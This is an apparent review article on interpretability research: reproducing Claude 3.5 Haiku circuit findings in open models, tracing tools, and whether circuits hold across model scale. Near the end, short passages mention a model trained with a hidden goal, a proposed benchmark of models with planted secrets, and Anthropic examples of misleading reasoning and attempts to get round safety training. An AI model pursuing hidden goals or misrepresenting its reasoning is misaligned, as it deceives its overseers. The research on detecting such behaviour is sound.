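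*Hopping Too Late* (2024) suggested that some failures may occur because the model identifies the linking person only after the layers that could supply the next fact have already run. The researchers took activity from a later layer, inserted it into an earlier layer at the same position, and let the model continue. This could correct up to 66% of the wrong answers, assuming the best choice of layers.

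Two-step recall had been found in other models before Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues cite earlier evidence that it is sometimes absent and does not explain everything, which agrees with the shortcut they found from Dallas to Austin. Their contribution was to show both routes for one prompt and to replace the Texas features with California ones. The earlier studies covered many prompts, so they are better evidence of how often models take both steps.

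### The same question in three languages

Many researchers had also found that models share representations between languages. Research on open models had typically shown that the middle layers process text in a language-neutral way, and that the model converts the result into a particular language near the output. Other researchers had found features that represent grammatical concepts across languages.

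Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they identified as multilingual, 20 were active in all three prompts, although only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. They could change each part of the task separately. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms from an English prompt, Haiku gave a synonym in the right language in all three cases. The synonym features had to be about four times as active as normal for this to work. They could also replace "small" with "hot", or change the language of the answer.

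These experiments changed more specific parts of the computation than the earlier ones did. The graphs still left out an important connection, because the features for opposites seem to work partly by changing where attention heads attend.

### Was rhyme planning new?

Lindsey and colleagues cite no close mechanistic precedent for a few of the Haiku findings. On medical diagnosis, they cite studies of models' diagnostic accuracy and usefulness to doctors, but none that traced an unstated diagnosis through a language model. On written reasoning, earlier studies had changed prompts or reasoning steps and shown that the text could misrepresent how a model reached its answer. The Haiku study then traced the internal steps by which the model worked backwards from a user's suggestion.

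It is harder to say whether rhyme planning had already been seen, because earlier studies had each found part of it. Lindsey and colleagues cite research showing that a language model's activity at one token can contain information about later tokens, and that changing this activity can affect those tokens. Another study found that a model's activity at the line breaks between paragraphs contains information about the topics of later paragraphs. Outside language models, Jenner and others had found that a chess-playing network represented future moves and used them to choose its current one.

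A model can predict a later word without planning it. It might predict "rabbit" because the text already makes that word likely, without using the prediction to choose the words in between. In Haiku, two possible rhymes were active before the line began, and suppressing the preferred one changed the words leading up to the end. None of the earlier language-model studies that Lindsey and colleagues describe shows both results, so the claim that rhyme planning was new holds in this narrow sense.

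An open model might also have revealed the rhyme planning seen in Claude. One earlier study found no evidence of planning in small language models and only tentative signs that larger ones look further ahead, which suggests that size matters. But that study did not use feature circuits to look for rhyme planning, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* has since searched for planning in open Qwen-3 models.

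## How far have outsiders been able to repeat and check the Claude results?

Outsiders have rebuilt Anthropic's method and repeated several of its findings on open models, but they cannot rerun the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. Researchers have found the same path from Dallas through Texas to Austin in at least two other models. Rhyme planning like Claude 3.5 Haiku's has been harder to find, and the open models that come closest are not the largest.

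### What Anthropic published about Haiku

Anthropic published its papers on Haiku, the interactive graphs behind them, examples of the text that activates each feature, and the code for the interface that displays the graphs. Haiku's weights remain private, and its transcoder appears to be private too. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) lists available transcoders only for Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. A Haiku transcoder would be of little use without the weights, because it takes the model's internal activity as its input. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has not released its software for training transcoders either.

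Outsiders can use the published material to check whether a feature's label fits the texts that activate it, and whether the connections in a graph support Anthropic's account. They cannot draw graphs for new prompts, so they have to rely on the published cases, which are selected successes, and cannot take a sample of their own. They also cannot repeat the interventions, which were the best evidence in the Haiku study. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) conclude in *What's the plan?* that the rhyme findings "cannot be independently reproduced", because the model is proprietary and the technique is complex.

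Outsiders can still test Anthropic's claims indirectly by studying open models. They can check whether attribution graphs describe real mechanisms in those models, and whether the models use mechanisms like Haiku's. A positive result makes the claim about Haiku more plausible but doesn't confirm it, and a negative result doesn't refute it, since Haiku may plan its rhymes even if a smaller model doesn't.

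### Tools for tracing open models

Two months after the papers appeared, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced circuit-tracer, a library that draws attribution graphs for open models. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote it as Anthropic Fellows, mentored by Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey. Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia, built the web version. The first graphs of Gemma-2-2B used transcoders that Google DeepMind had already trained and released as part of Gemma Scope.

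A user gives circuit-tracer a model, a set of transcoders and a prompt. The library takes the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if a smaller set accounts for 95% of the probability, and calculates which features contributed to them. The user can then prune, label and test the resulting graph as Anthropic's researchers did. Circuit-tracer handles models of up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for earlier open tools for feature circuits. Hanna and colleagues recommend a graphics processor with at least 15 GB of memory for Gemma-2-2B and up to 40 GB for larger models.

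People without such hardware can use Neuronpedia, which requires no programming. Its founder reported in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) that users had generated almost 5,000 graphs there by mid-June 2025. The total had passed 7,000 by August. These counts indicate how many people could try the method, but not how many graphs anyone interpreted or tested.

The nonprofit EleutherAI released its own library for the method, and the company Goodfire built one for internal use. Their success suggests that Anthropic described the method well enough for others to follow. The developers of circuit-tracer were less independent, because Ameisen and Lindsey, who led the original work, also co-wrote the library's paper.

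In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published a joint review. Four teams had split the work of training and comparing eleven types of transcoder, according to Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*. Lindsey and colleagues scored the resulting graphs for GPT-2 on 260 prompts. Cross-layer transcoders generally did better than per-layer ones, even with the same number of parameters, which supports Anthropic's original choice. But the per-layer versions were not dramatically worse, and they are much easier to train.

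The teams disagreed with Anthropic on one practical point, whether a transcoder's training data needs to be shuffled token by token. Anthropic had reported that a transcoder performs significantly worse without this shuffling. The review found that leaving it out made training less stable but hardly changed the final result, so outsiders who relied only on Anthropic's paper might shuffle the data unnecessarily.

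### Two-step recall in Gemma

The Dallas example was among the first that researchers repeated. Given "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Gemma-2-2B activates "Texas" features and then features that promote "Austin". Its graph also contains direct paths from Dallas to Austin, as Haiku's did.

Hanna and colleagues tested the Texas step with a cross-layer transcoder of 2.5 million features. They found California features by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. They then set the Texas features to −4 times their normal activation and the California features to 10 times theirs. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. In a test on Neuronpedia, suppressing the Texas features alone made the model answer "Albany", the capital of New York. Suppressing the features for "capital" made it answer "Texas".

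The results closely match Haiku's, and they come from a model that the review calls relatively weak. The evidence has the same limitation as Anthropic's, because the researchers had to push the features far outside their normal range. They applied the change only in layers 16 to 21, a range they chose to be late enough for every altered feature to take effect.

Hanna and colleagues also repeated a result on languages. Gemma-2-2B continues the Spanish sentence "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" ("Fact: Michael Jordan plays") with "baloncesto en la NBA". Its graph contains separate features for basketball and for Spanish. When the researchers reversed the Spanish features throughout the sentence, the model continued with "basket for the Boston Celtics". This continuation is in English but still about basketball, which supports Anthropic's claim that a model can represent an idea separately from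 the language it will use.

### Testing the method on known circuits

Finding a Texas step in a second model shows that Haiku is not unusual, but it doesn't establish whether attribution graphs describe either model accurately. GPT-2 small allows a better test because researchers had already worked out its greater-than circuit without transcoders. Goodfire's researchers had the model supply the end year of a war that began in 1711, traced its answer in an attribution graph and compared the graph with the earlier account.

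Goodfire found features that help the model choose a later year, but the details differed from the earlier account, in which a few MLP layers favour years above the start year. In Goodfire's graph, some features are active only when the start year is close to 11, and these promote larger numbers and suppress smaller ones. Others promote large numbers whatever the start year is, which is better than guessing but often wrong. One feature promotes even numbers after an odd start year, although this has nothing to do with which year is later.

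Lindsey and colleagues think the transcoder's sparsity penalty probably produces the narrow features. They suggest that comparing graphs for many start years could reveal the more general circuit. Both accounts describe the same model doing the same task, so the difference between them comes from the method. Haiku's graphs should show the same effect, but there is no earlier account to compare them with.

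Rhyme features raise a similar question. To find a word that rhymes with "bent", open models appear to combine features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and even "-es" with features for the rhyme itself. The review doesn't settle whether the model really combines several imperfect clues or the transcoder split one feature into pieces.

Attribution graphs have also helped researchers find mechanisms that Anthropic had not described. One study used them to examine how Llama-3.2-1B processes sentence openings such as "Because the suspect changed the file", which could continue with "he was arrested" or "was discarded". The model has features that mark the end of a clause and the subject of a sentence, and changing these features changed how the model continued the sentence.

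The reviewers say the behaviours and mechanisms found in small models were often less "exciting" than Haiku's. They also report that there were often too many error nodes for them to trace the important circuits.

### Does rhyme planning appear in open models?

Several teams have looked for rhyme planning in open models, and their conclusions depend partly on what they count as planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* sets two conditions. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to produce that word (forward planning), and the representation must also make the model choose earlier words that prepare for the later one (backward planning). Haiku met both conditions in the "rabbit" example.

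In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma-2-2B the carrot prompt from the Haiku study. The model continued, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The researchers used sparse autoencoders to look for features that promoted a future word and changed the line when suppressed early. No feature met both conditions, so Gemma-2-2B improvised the line rather than planning it. The features for "habit" affected the output only at the last step, where the model seemed to combine clues about sound with clues about compulsion from "had to grab".

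Gemma-2-2B does not plan on every task, but it did prepare for a token several steps ahead in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which Python numbers as 1. A feature promoting "1" was already active while the model was predicting the comma after the list's name. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma and the "1", so it failed the task.

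#### Qwen-3 models

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, by Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen, begins with a much simpler test on Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the next word should be "an", but only because "accountant" comes after it. The two smallest models always predicted "a". The 14-billion-parameter model predicted "an" on more than 80% of the prompts that required it.

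Its graphs contained "accountant" features that activated features for saying "an". Switching off such features made the models less likely to choose "an" in cases they had gotten right, and raising the features to five times their normal activation helped in cases the models had gotten wrong. Raising them also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which suggests that these models contain the same mechanism in a weaker form.

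Couplets gave a different result. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. Its graphs show that it starts the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, it attends back to the end of the first line and retrieves features that represent the rhyme's sound, whereas Haiku's features represented particular words such as "rabbit".

Hanna and Ameisen then suppressed the original rhyme at the end of the first line and activated another. The largest model switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so it passed the test for forward planning. To test backward planning, they removed the last word of each new line and asked the model to supply it, still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model found a rhyme no more often than when they gave it the words of its original line, so the words of the new line had not set up the new rhyme.

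The researchers found occasional planning a few words ahead. In a minority of couplets, a feature for a word such as "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". Activating such features in ordinary stories sometimes made the model write the whole phrase.

#### Steering 23 models

Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion with a simpler method. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. For each pair of rhymes, such as "-ing" and "-ight", they calculated

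steering vector = 1.5 × (average activity for lines ending in "-ight" − average activity for lines ending in "-ing")

They added this vector to the model's activity at one token near the end of the first line and let the model write the second. In one example, Gemma-2-9B without steering followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With steering, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", which departs from the original well before the last word.

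Maar and colleagues found that steering worked in every model, although less well in those that rhymed worst. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word of each second line and had the model complete the line without seeing the first. The models restored the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the line had made that rhyme more likely. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme at similar rates. They concluded that implicit planning is universal in these models, from one billion parameters up.

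The tests differed, which may explain why this appears to conflict with the Qwen-3 results. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line in the prompt and continued to steer, so the model had the rhyme whatever the second line contained. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the words of the second could help the model find the rhyme. This makes their test more sensitive to small adjustments, and a model that adapts only its last few words, as Qwen-3 sometimes does, could pass it without having planned the whole line.

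Unlike the Haiku study, Maar and colleagues tested almost every model both before and after instruction tuning, a form of chat fine-tuning. The tuned models generally scored higher, but the base models also planned rhymes, so rhyme planning does not depend on that training, at least in open models and by this measure.

#### Where the model keeps the plan

In most of the 23 models, steering worked only on the last word of the first line. This is weaker evidence for planning, because changing the activity at a last word such as "wing" is much like changing the word itself, and the model could attend back to that word when producing the rhyme. In Haiku, the planned words were active on the line break. Among the 23 models, steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B.

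Ma and Rui (2026) studied this difference in *Where's the Plan?*. They tested 14 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters by patching activity from one couplet into another. For example, they ran a line ending in "fright" but inserted activity from the same line ending in "fear", then checked which rhyme the model used. The table gives the share of second lines that used the inserted rhyme when the researchers patched every layer at one position.

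| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used information stored at the line break. In its early layers, patching the last word changed the rhyme. Around layer 30 this effect dropped sharply, and patching the line break began to change the rhyme instead, with a peak of 63% at layer 33. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 move most of the information from the last word to the line break. Using path patching, Ma and Rui recovered 90% of the peak effect through those heads alone, while randomly chosen heads had no effect.

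The other models often stored information about the rhyme at the line break without using it. In the largest Qwen and Llama models, simple classifiers could predict the coming rhyme from the activity at that position, but replacing that activity had almost no effect. Classifier results alone would have suggested that these models were planning the rhyme. Anthropic's evidence for Haiku was stronger because it included interventions at the line break.

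Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts, so their percentages are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 63% peak runs from 48% to 78%. They also measured only the final rhyme, not whether the words before it prepared for it. Maar and colleagues tested that in Gemma-3-27B and found that steering also changed the wording of the line. Based on these two studies, Gemma-3-27B is the closest known open counterpart to Haiku on this task. Neither study included an attribution graph of the model, so they do not show whether it plans a particular word or considers two candidates, as Haiku did.

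Rhyme planning does not start at one particular model size. Its weakest form appears at one billion parameters, but a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters uses the line break while a Llama model with 70 billion does not. Ma and Rui could not say what distinguishes Gemma-3-27B from the others.

### The cost of a transcoder

Maar and colleagues avoided transcoders partly because of the computation they require, as did Ma and Rui. Anthropic estimated that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma-2-2B would take about 210 hours on one H100, a powerful Nvidia AI processor. For the 9-billion-parameter version, with 5 million features and three times as much training text, it estimated 3,844 hours. That is about 18 times the training time for a model with 4.5 times as many parameters.

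Memory is another obstacle. Because cross-layer features write to their own layer and every later one, a model with L layers requires

L × (L + 1) / 2

decoder matrices. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, which gives 351 matrices, compared with 26 for a set of per-layer transcoders with the same features.

The training data also takes up a lot of space. Lindsey and colleagues calculated that storing the activity of all layers of a one-billion-parameter Llama model for one billion tokens requires more than 130 terabytes. Most researchers instead generate the activity in small batches and discard it after use.

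Draye and colleagues have since reduced the computing resources the process requires. With their open library, they trained a cross-layer transcoder with about one million features for Llama-3.2-1B, using 300 million tokens. Training took 17 hours on eight H100s. Compression reduced the stored activity from about 20 terabytes to 4, but lost some accuracy. Their transcoders for this model and GPT-2 had replacement scores of about 0.8, similar to those of earlier implementations. A university group can afford this for a model of one billion parameters, but the cost rises steeply with model size.

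### Tracing neurons directly

Outsiders may not need a transcoder to find small circuits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a 2026 study led by researchers at the nonprofit Transluce, found that circuits made of ordinary MLP neurons can be about as small as those made of sparse autoencoder features.

Two changes made this possible. Each neuron in an MLP layer produces one number, and a matrix then mixes these numbers into the layer's output. Earlier comparisons had represented neurons by the mixed output, and using the numbers from before the mixing made circuits about 100 times smaller. The researchers also replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which holds the model's non-linear steps fixed, much as an attribution graph does, and needs one backward pass where their version of integrated gradients needed ten. About 200 neurons were then enough to reproduce Llama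 3.1 8B's behaviour on subject–verb agreement almost perfectly.

The researchers repeated the Dallas example in the instruction-tuned version of the same model. Their method identified 257 neurons, and they selected 23 that had clear descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Anthropic had found in Haiku, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing the activity of any group except "state" altered the model's answer in the expected way. When they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, the model named the capitals of other states.

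They also tested one "say a capital" neuron on 50 questions about different cities. Changing its activity alone made the model name the state instead of the capital in most cases. This is better evidence that the mechanism is general than a result from a single prompt would be.

The Texas step also appears here in a third model, without the use of a transcoder. This answers the objection that the transcoder might have created the step in Haiku and Gemma. But the researchers' expectations could have influenced which 23 of the 257 neurons they selected, since they already knew which groups Anthropic had reported.

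Neuron circuits have no error nodes, because they use the model's own parts. But the study compared neurons with sparse autoencoders, not with the cross-layer transcoders that Anthropic used, so it does not show whether neurons or transcoders would give a clearer graph of Haiku. A reasonably complete circuit also contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. And because the method needs the model's weights, it makes open models easier to study, but outsiders can't use it on closed ones.

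### Findings that small models cannot reproduce

Most of the open models in which researchers have traced feature circuits are much smaller than those they have tested with steering or patching. Hanna and Ameisen described their Qwen-3 study, which covered models with up to 14 billion parameters, as the largest study of feature circuits in open models to date. They named the shortage of transcoders for large models as a major obstacle.

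The limited ability of open models also makes the Claude results harder to repeat. This work has not closely reproduced Haiku's tendency to work backwards from an answer the user suggests, because Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters struggle with such tasks. Hanna and Ameisen expect circuit tracing to work on this behaviour once open models are capable enough. In November 2025, Hanna and colleagues knew of no systematic study that had used circuits to examine misleading written reasoning, refusals or attempts to get around safety training, although Anthropic had published examples of all three.

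The model with a hidden goal is even harder to check. It was a private research model, so outsiders would need to train or obtain a similar one even if they had access to Claude. Its goal also shows up in many kinds of behaviour rather than in one telling word. Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing backwards from a direction in the model's activity that represents a general action, such as making a particular suggestion, but researchers would first have to find that direction.

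The August 2025 review proposed a benchmark of models with planted secrets, ranging from a single hidden word to a complex goal. Researchers who did not know the secrets would try to discover them with different tools, and the benchmark's creators could check their answers. This would be a harder test than Anthropic's own study, in which the researchers already knew the goal.

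## Do circuits found in small models hold in large ones?

On simple tasks, larger models tend to follow the same steps as smaller ones, but with different attention heads and usually more of them. The best evidence comes from open models of up to about 3 billion parameters. Evidence from models above that size is more limited, and some of it concerns abilities that the smaller models in the same comparison lacked.

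### One algorithm across the Pythia family

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) compared circuits across model sizes and stages of training. They used the Pythia models because these were trained on the same data and each has 154 public checkpoints. The tasks were IOI, greater-than, subject–verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she" for a named person. In models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they ranked connections with EAP and integrated gradients, then looked for the smallest circuit that recovered at least 80% of the model's performance. They also measured performance in the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models, where finding circuits would have taken too much compute.

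All but the weakest model reached similar final scores, and most learned a given task after training on a similar amount of text. The relevant attention heads also formed at similar times. Name movers, for example, formed after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training.

The individual heads did not keep their roles. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads compensated, and performance held steady. To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, the researchers divided the IOI circuit into three steps. Induction and duplicate token heads inform the S-inhibition heads, which redirect the name movers, which set the output together with copy suppression heads. For each step, they used path patching to calculate

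share explained = effect of ablating the expected heads / effect of ablating everything that could influence the same step

In models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step. They changed little during training after the circuit formed. The heads that perform a function can therefore change while the algorithm stays the same.

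Some details varied between models. The 160-million-parameter model has no duplicate token heads in its circuit, while the larger ones do. Copy suppression heads help the Pythia models by lowering the score of the wrong name, but in GPT-2 small they lower the score of the right one. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, with a correlation between model size and circuit size that ranged from 0.6 on the pronoun task to 0.9 on the greater-than task.

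The researchers tested the algorithm only on IOI, and they designed their scores around steps they already expected. A share of 50% leaves half of a step's effect unexplained. They caution that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms, and that they cannot tell from one family of models what happens in others.

### Successor heads in three families

In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) looked in several model families for successor heads, which take an item from an ordered list and promote the next one, so "Monday" leads to "Tuesday" and "1" to "2". These heads contribute to the greater-than task in the Pythia models.

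The researchers identified them from the weights. For each token t, they calculated how the head would change the logits if it attended only to that token:

effect on logits = W_U · W_OV · MLP₀(W_E · t)

W_E turns the token into a vector, MLP₀ is the first MLP layer, W_OV is the head's OV circuit and W_U is the final matrix. The head is correct on "Monday" if it promotes "Tuesday" more than any other day. Gould and colleagues called a head a successor head if it was correct on more than half the tokens from eight kinds of list, including numbers, months and letters. They found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

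They examined the strongest such head in Pythia-1.4B more closely. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found ten features that the head uses, one for each final digit of an item's position in its list. The feature for 2, for example, is active on "2", "32", "second" and "February". A simple classifier trained to read this digit from numbers also got it right for 94 of 102 items in the other lists. The researchers saw similar representations in other models.

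This is good evidence that one operation recurs across sizes and families. But the test assumes that the head already attends to the right token, so it doesn't show whether different models find that token the same way.

### Does architecture matter more than size?

More recent comparisons between model families give mixed results. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits for modular arithmetic in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models are between 52% and 82% similar in structure. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) finds that circuits differed between architectures even among models of about a billion parameters. It argues that if the same is true above 70 billion, a circuit found in Llama 3 70B would not carry over to Claude or GPT-4, but nobody has tested this at that size.

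Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, attributes much of the difference to grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values. The Qwen2.5 models use it, but the Pythia models don't. The table shows how many heads Venkatesh had to remove, starting with the most important, to cause 80% of the possible damage. The factual-recall column uses facts that every tested model in the family knew.

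| Model | IOI | Induction | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that large models may be easier to study than researchers assume, since most leading models share keys and values in a similar way. But the two families also differ in their training data and tokenizers. In the two larger Qwen models, the most important head for both IOI and factual recall is in the first layer. Every later layer depends on that layer's output, so removing the head may disrupt the model's processing in general. Venkatesh's control tests don't rule this out because they removed heads from other layers.

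Circuits can also look more different than they are because the search is unreliable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) ran the search algorithm ACDC three times for each of five input conditions, in Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. About 1% of the connections found in only one condition appeared in all three runs, compared with 57% to 82% of those common to all five conditions. Using only the common connections, the models gave the correct token 72% to 107% of the probability they gave it using the full circuit. Much of the variation outside the common connections was therefore noise, and comparisons between models may contain similar noise.

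*What, Where, and How* (2026) found circuits for the same concepts in two models trained on code, but the models processed those concepts in different layers, and the circuits built up in different ways. Two models are too few to show whether architecture, training data or chance caused the differences. The results fit those from Pythia, where the algorithm was more stable than the attention heads that carried it out.

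### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

Google DeepMind's research model Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads. It is much closer in size to commercial models than the other research models in which people had traced circuits, so researchers could use it to test whether circuit-tracing methods would work at that scale.

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The researchers chose this task partly because smaller models in the same family fail it. The table shows the models' accuracy when scored on the letter of the answer and on its text. Guessing would give about 25%.

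| Parameters | Letter | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model had stored some of the answers but could not give the letters that labelled them. A test that needed no stored knowledge confirmed this. It asked only which option matched a given piece of text, and only the largest model did better than chance.

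#### What carried over from small models

Three standard methods worked on Chinchilla with little change: calculating each component's direct effect on the logits, inspecting attention patterns, and activation patching. Forty-five components (32 attention heads and 13 MLP layers) accounted for 80% of the total positive direct effect. When the researchers ran Chinchilla on one question and patched in these components' outputs from another, the model mostly gave the second question's answer.

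The most informative of the 45 were "correct letter" heads. They appear to work as follows:

1. "Content gatherer" heads attend from the last token to the text of the correct option and bring information about it to the last position.
2. The correct letter heads use this information in their queries and attend to that option's letter.
3. They copy the letter to the output.

The evidence for the content gatherers is preliminary. The researchers did not try to explain how Chinchilla determines which option is correct, so they traced only the end of the circuit.

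#### What remained unclear

The researchers also wanted to know what information the correct letter heads use to match an answer with its letter. They compressed each head's queries and keys to three dimensions without harming performance on normal questions. They guessed that these dimensions represent an option's place in the list, such as "second item".

They tested this by changing the prompts. Changing the punctuation between the options or removing the introductory sentence made no significant difference. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With numbers as labels, Chinchilla itself did badly and the correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing. The heads therefore seem to use both general information about list position and something specific to the usual four letters.

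Patching also showed that the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. The researchers could not explain why, but they suspected that later parts of the model correct for overconfidence, or that mixing activity from two prompts had side effects. Finding the important components in a large model was much easier than working out what information they use.

#### The same task in smaller open models

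Later open models can answer multiple-choice questions at a fraction of Chinchilla's size. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) studied two of them, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, by training classifiers to predict the answer from the models' activity at different points in the prompt. At the line break after the last option, the classifiers could already identify the chosen option, but they could identify its letter only later, close to where the model had to answer.

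To separate position from letter, the researchers shuffled the letters but kept the options in the same order. Classifiers at the line break could still identify the correct option's position but no longer its letter, while those near the answer could identify its letter but no longer its position. The models therefore seem to choose an option first and then find its letter, which fits the separate roles of Chinchilla's content gatherers and correct letter heads. Wong and colleagues report that patching experiments support this order. They also cite *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), which used patching to show that attention heads in the middle layers help predict the letter.

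A 3-billion-parameter Llama model can thus do a multiple-choice task that a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model could not. Lieberum and colleagues had anticipated this, suggesting that the ability appeared late because multiple-choice questions were rare in the training data, not because the task was inherently hard.

### Shared features across languages in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's main comparison between a small model and a production model concerns language. When Claude 3.5 Haiku names the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese, the circuit has the same two parts, and the first uses mostly the same features in every language:

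- features for small size and for opposites together lead to features for saying that something is large;
- features for the language of the prompt, which respond to cues such as the opening quotation mark, select the right word for "large".

To see whether this sharing extends beyond one question, Lindsey and colleagues had Claude translate paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese. For each pair of versions and each layer, they calculated

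overlap = number of features active in both versions / number of features active in either version

If 100 features are active in both versions, 150 only in the English one and 150 only in the French one, the overlap is 100/400, or 25%. Some features are active in almost any text, so the researchers also measured the overlap between unrelated paragraphs as a baseline.

The overlap in features between languages was low in the first and last layers, which deal with the words of a particular language, and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Haiku than in the smaller model, 18L. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, Haiku shares more than twice as much between languages. The increase was most noticeable for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese. English and French have many similar spellings, which could account for some of their shared features. Chinese has a different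 script, so the increase for the pairs that include it is better evidence that Haiku represents shared meaning.

Because the comparison covers only two models, it cannot separate the effect of size from the effects of differences in training or transcoder quality. The measure also counts active features without showing how they are connected, so a high overlap doesn't prove that two languages share a circuit.

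Anthropic later noticed that overlap rises with the length of the text, so stray activations might have been inflating it. To check, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, compared single sentences from English paragraphs with their French translations. The last sentences overlapped more than the first, although they were not longer on average. In unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences overlapped less than the first. This suggests that the model builds a fuller representation of the meaning as it reads, although Anthropic describes the results as preliminary. Because overlap rises with length, scores are comparable only for texts of similar length.

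#### Do models think in English?

Research on open models had suggested that English has a special role. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, used the logit lens, which applies a model's final matrix to activity from earlier layers to show which words are most likely at that point. With French, German, Dutch and Mandarin text, the important words appeared first in English and then in the target language. Steering vectors also worked better when the researchers calculated them from English text. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) took an intermediate position, which Lindsey and colleagues summarise as saying that the representations are multilingual but closest to English.

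Haiku's circuit supports a similar conclusion. Its middle layers use features that respond to many languages, but these features connect more strongly to English output words than to words in other languages. Features for English quotation marks also suppress features that would hold back the English word "large". Lindsey and colleagues therefore describe English as the default output.

These results can be reconciled because the logit lens shows which output words a representation is closest to. A multilingual feature that connects more strongly to "large" than to its French equivalent would appear English in the logit lens, even if it responds equally to both languages.

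Outside researchers have since reached a similar conclusion using Anthropic's method. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) describes a representation common to all the languages tested, with language-specific processing in later layers. Changing a small set of features changed the output language.

### OpenAI's weight-sparse models

OpenAI tried a different way of using small models to understand larger ones by training models whose circuits are easy to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then connects to a few others, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

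The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that reached a set level of performance when everything outside it was replaced with average values. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, or dense, model that predicted text equally well.

The quotation-mark circuit has only 12 nodes and nine connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another represents whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model predicts next.

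OpenAI released the models' weights, so outsiders can study them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights could be explained one at a time, which was not true of dense models such as Pythia-70M.

#### Linking sparse and dense models

A readable circuit in a sparse model is more useful if ordinary dense models work the same way. One such circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, so the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake. The sparse model made that mistake, and so did similarly capable dense models. This suggests that the dense models may use the same algorithm, but different mechanisms can also produce the same error.

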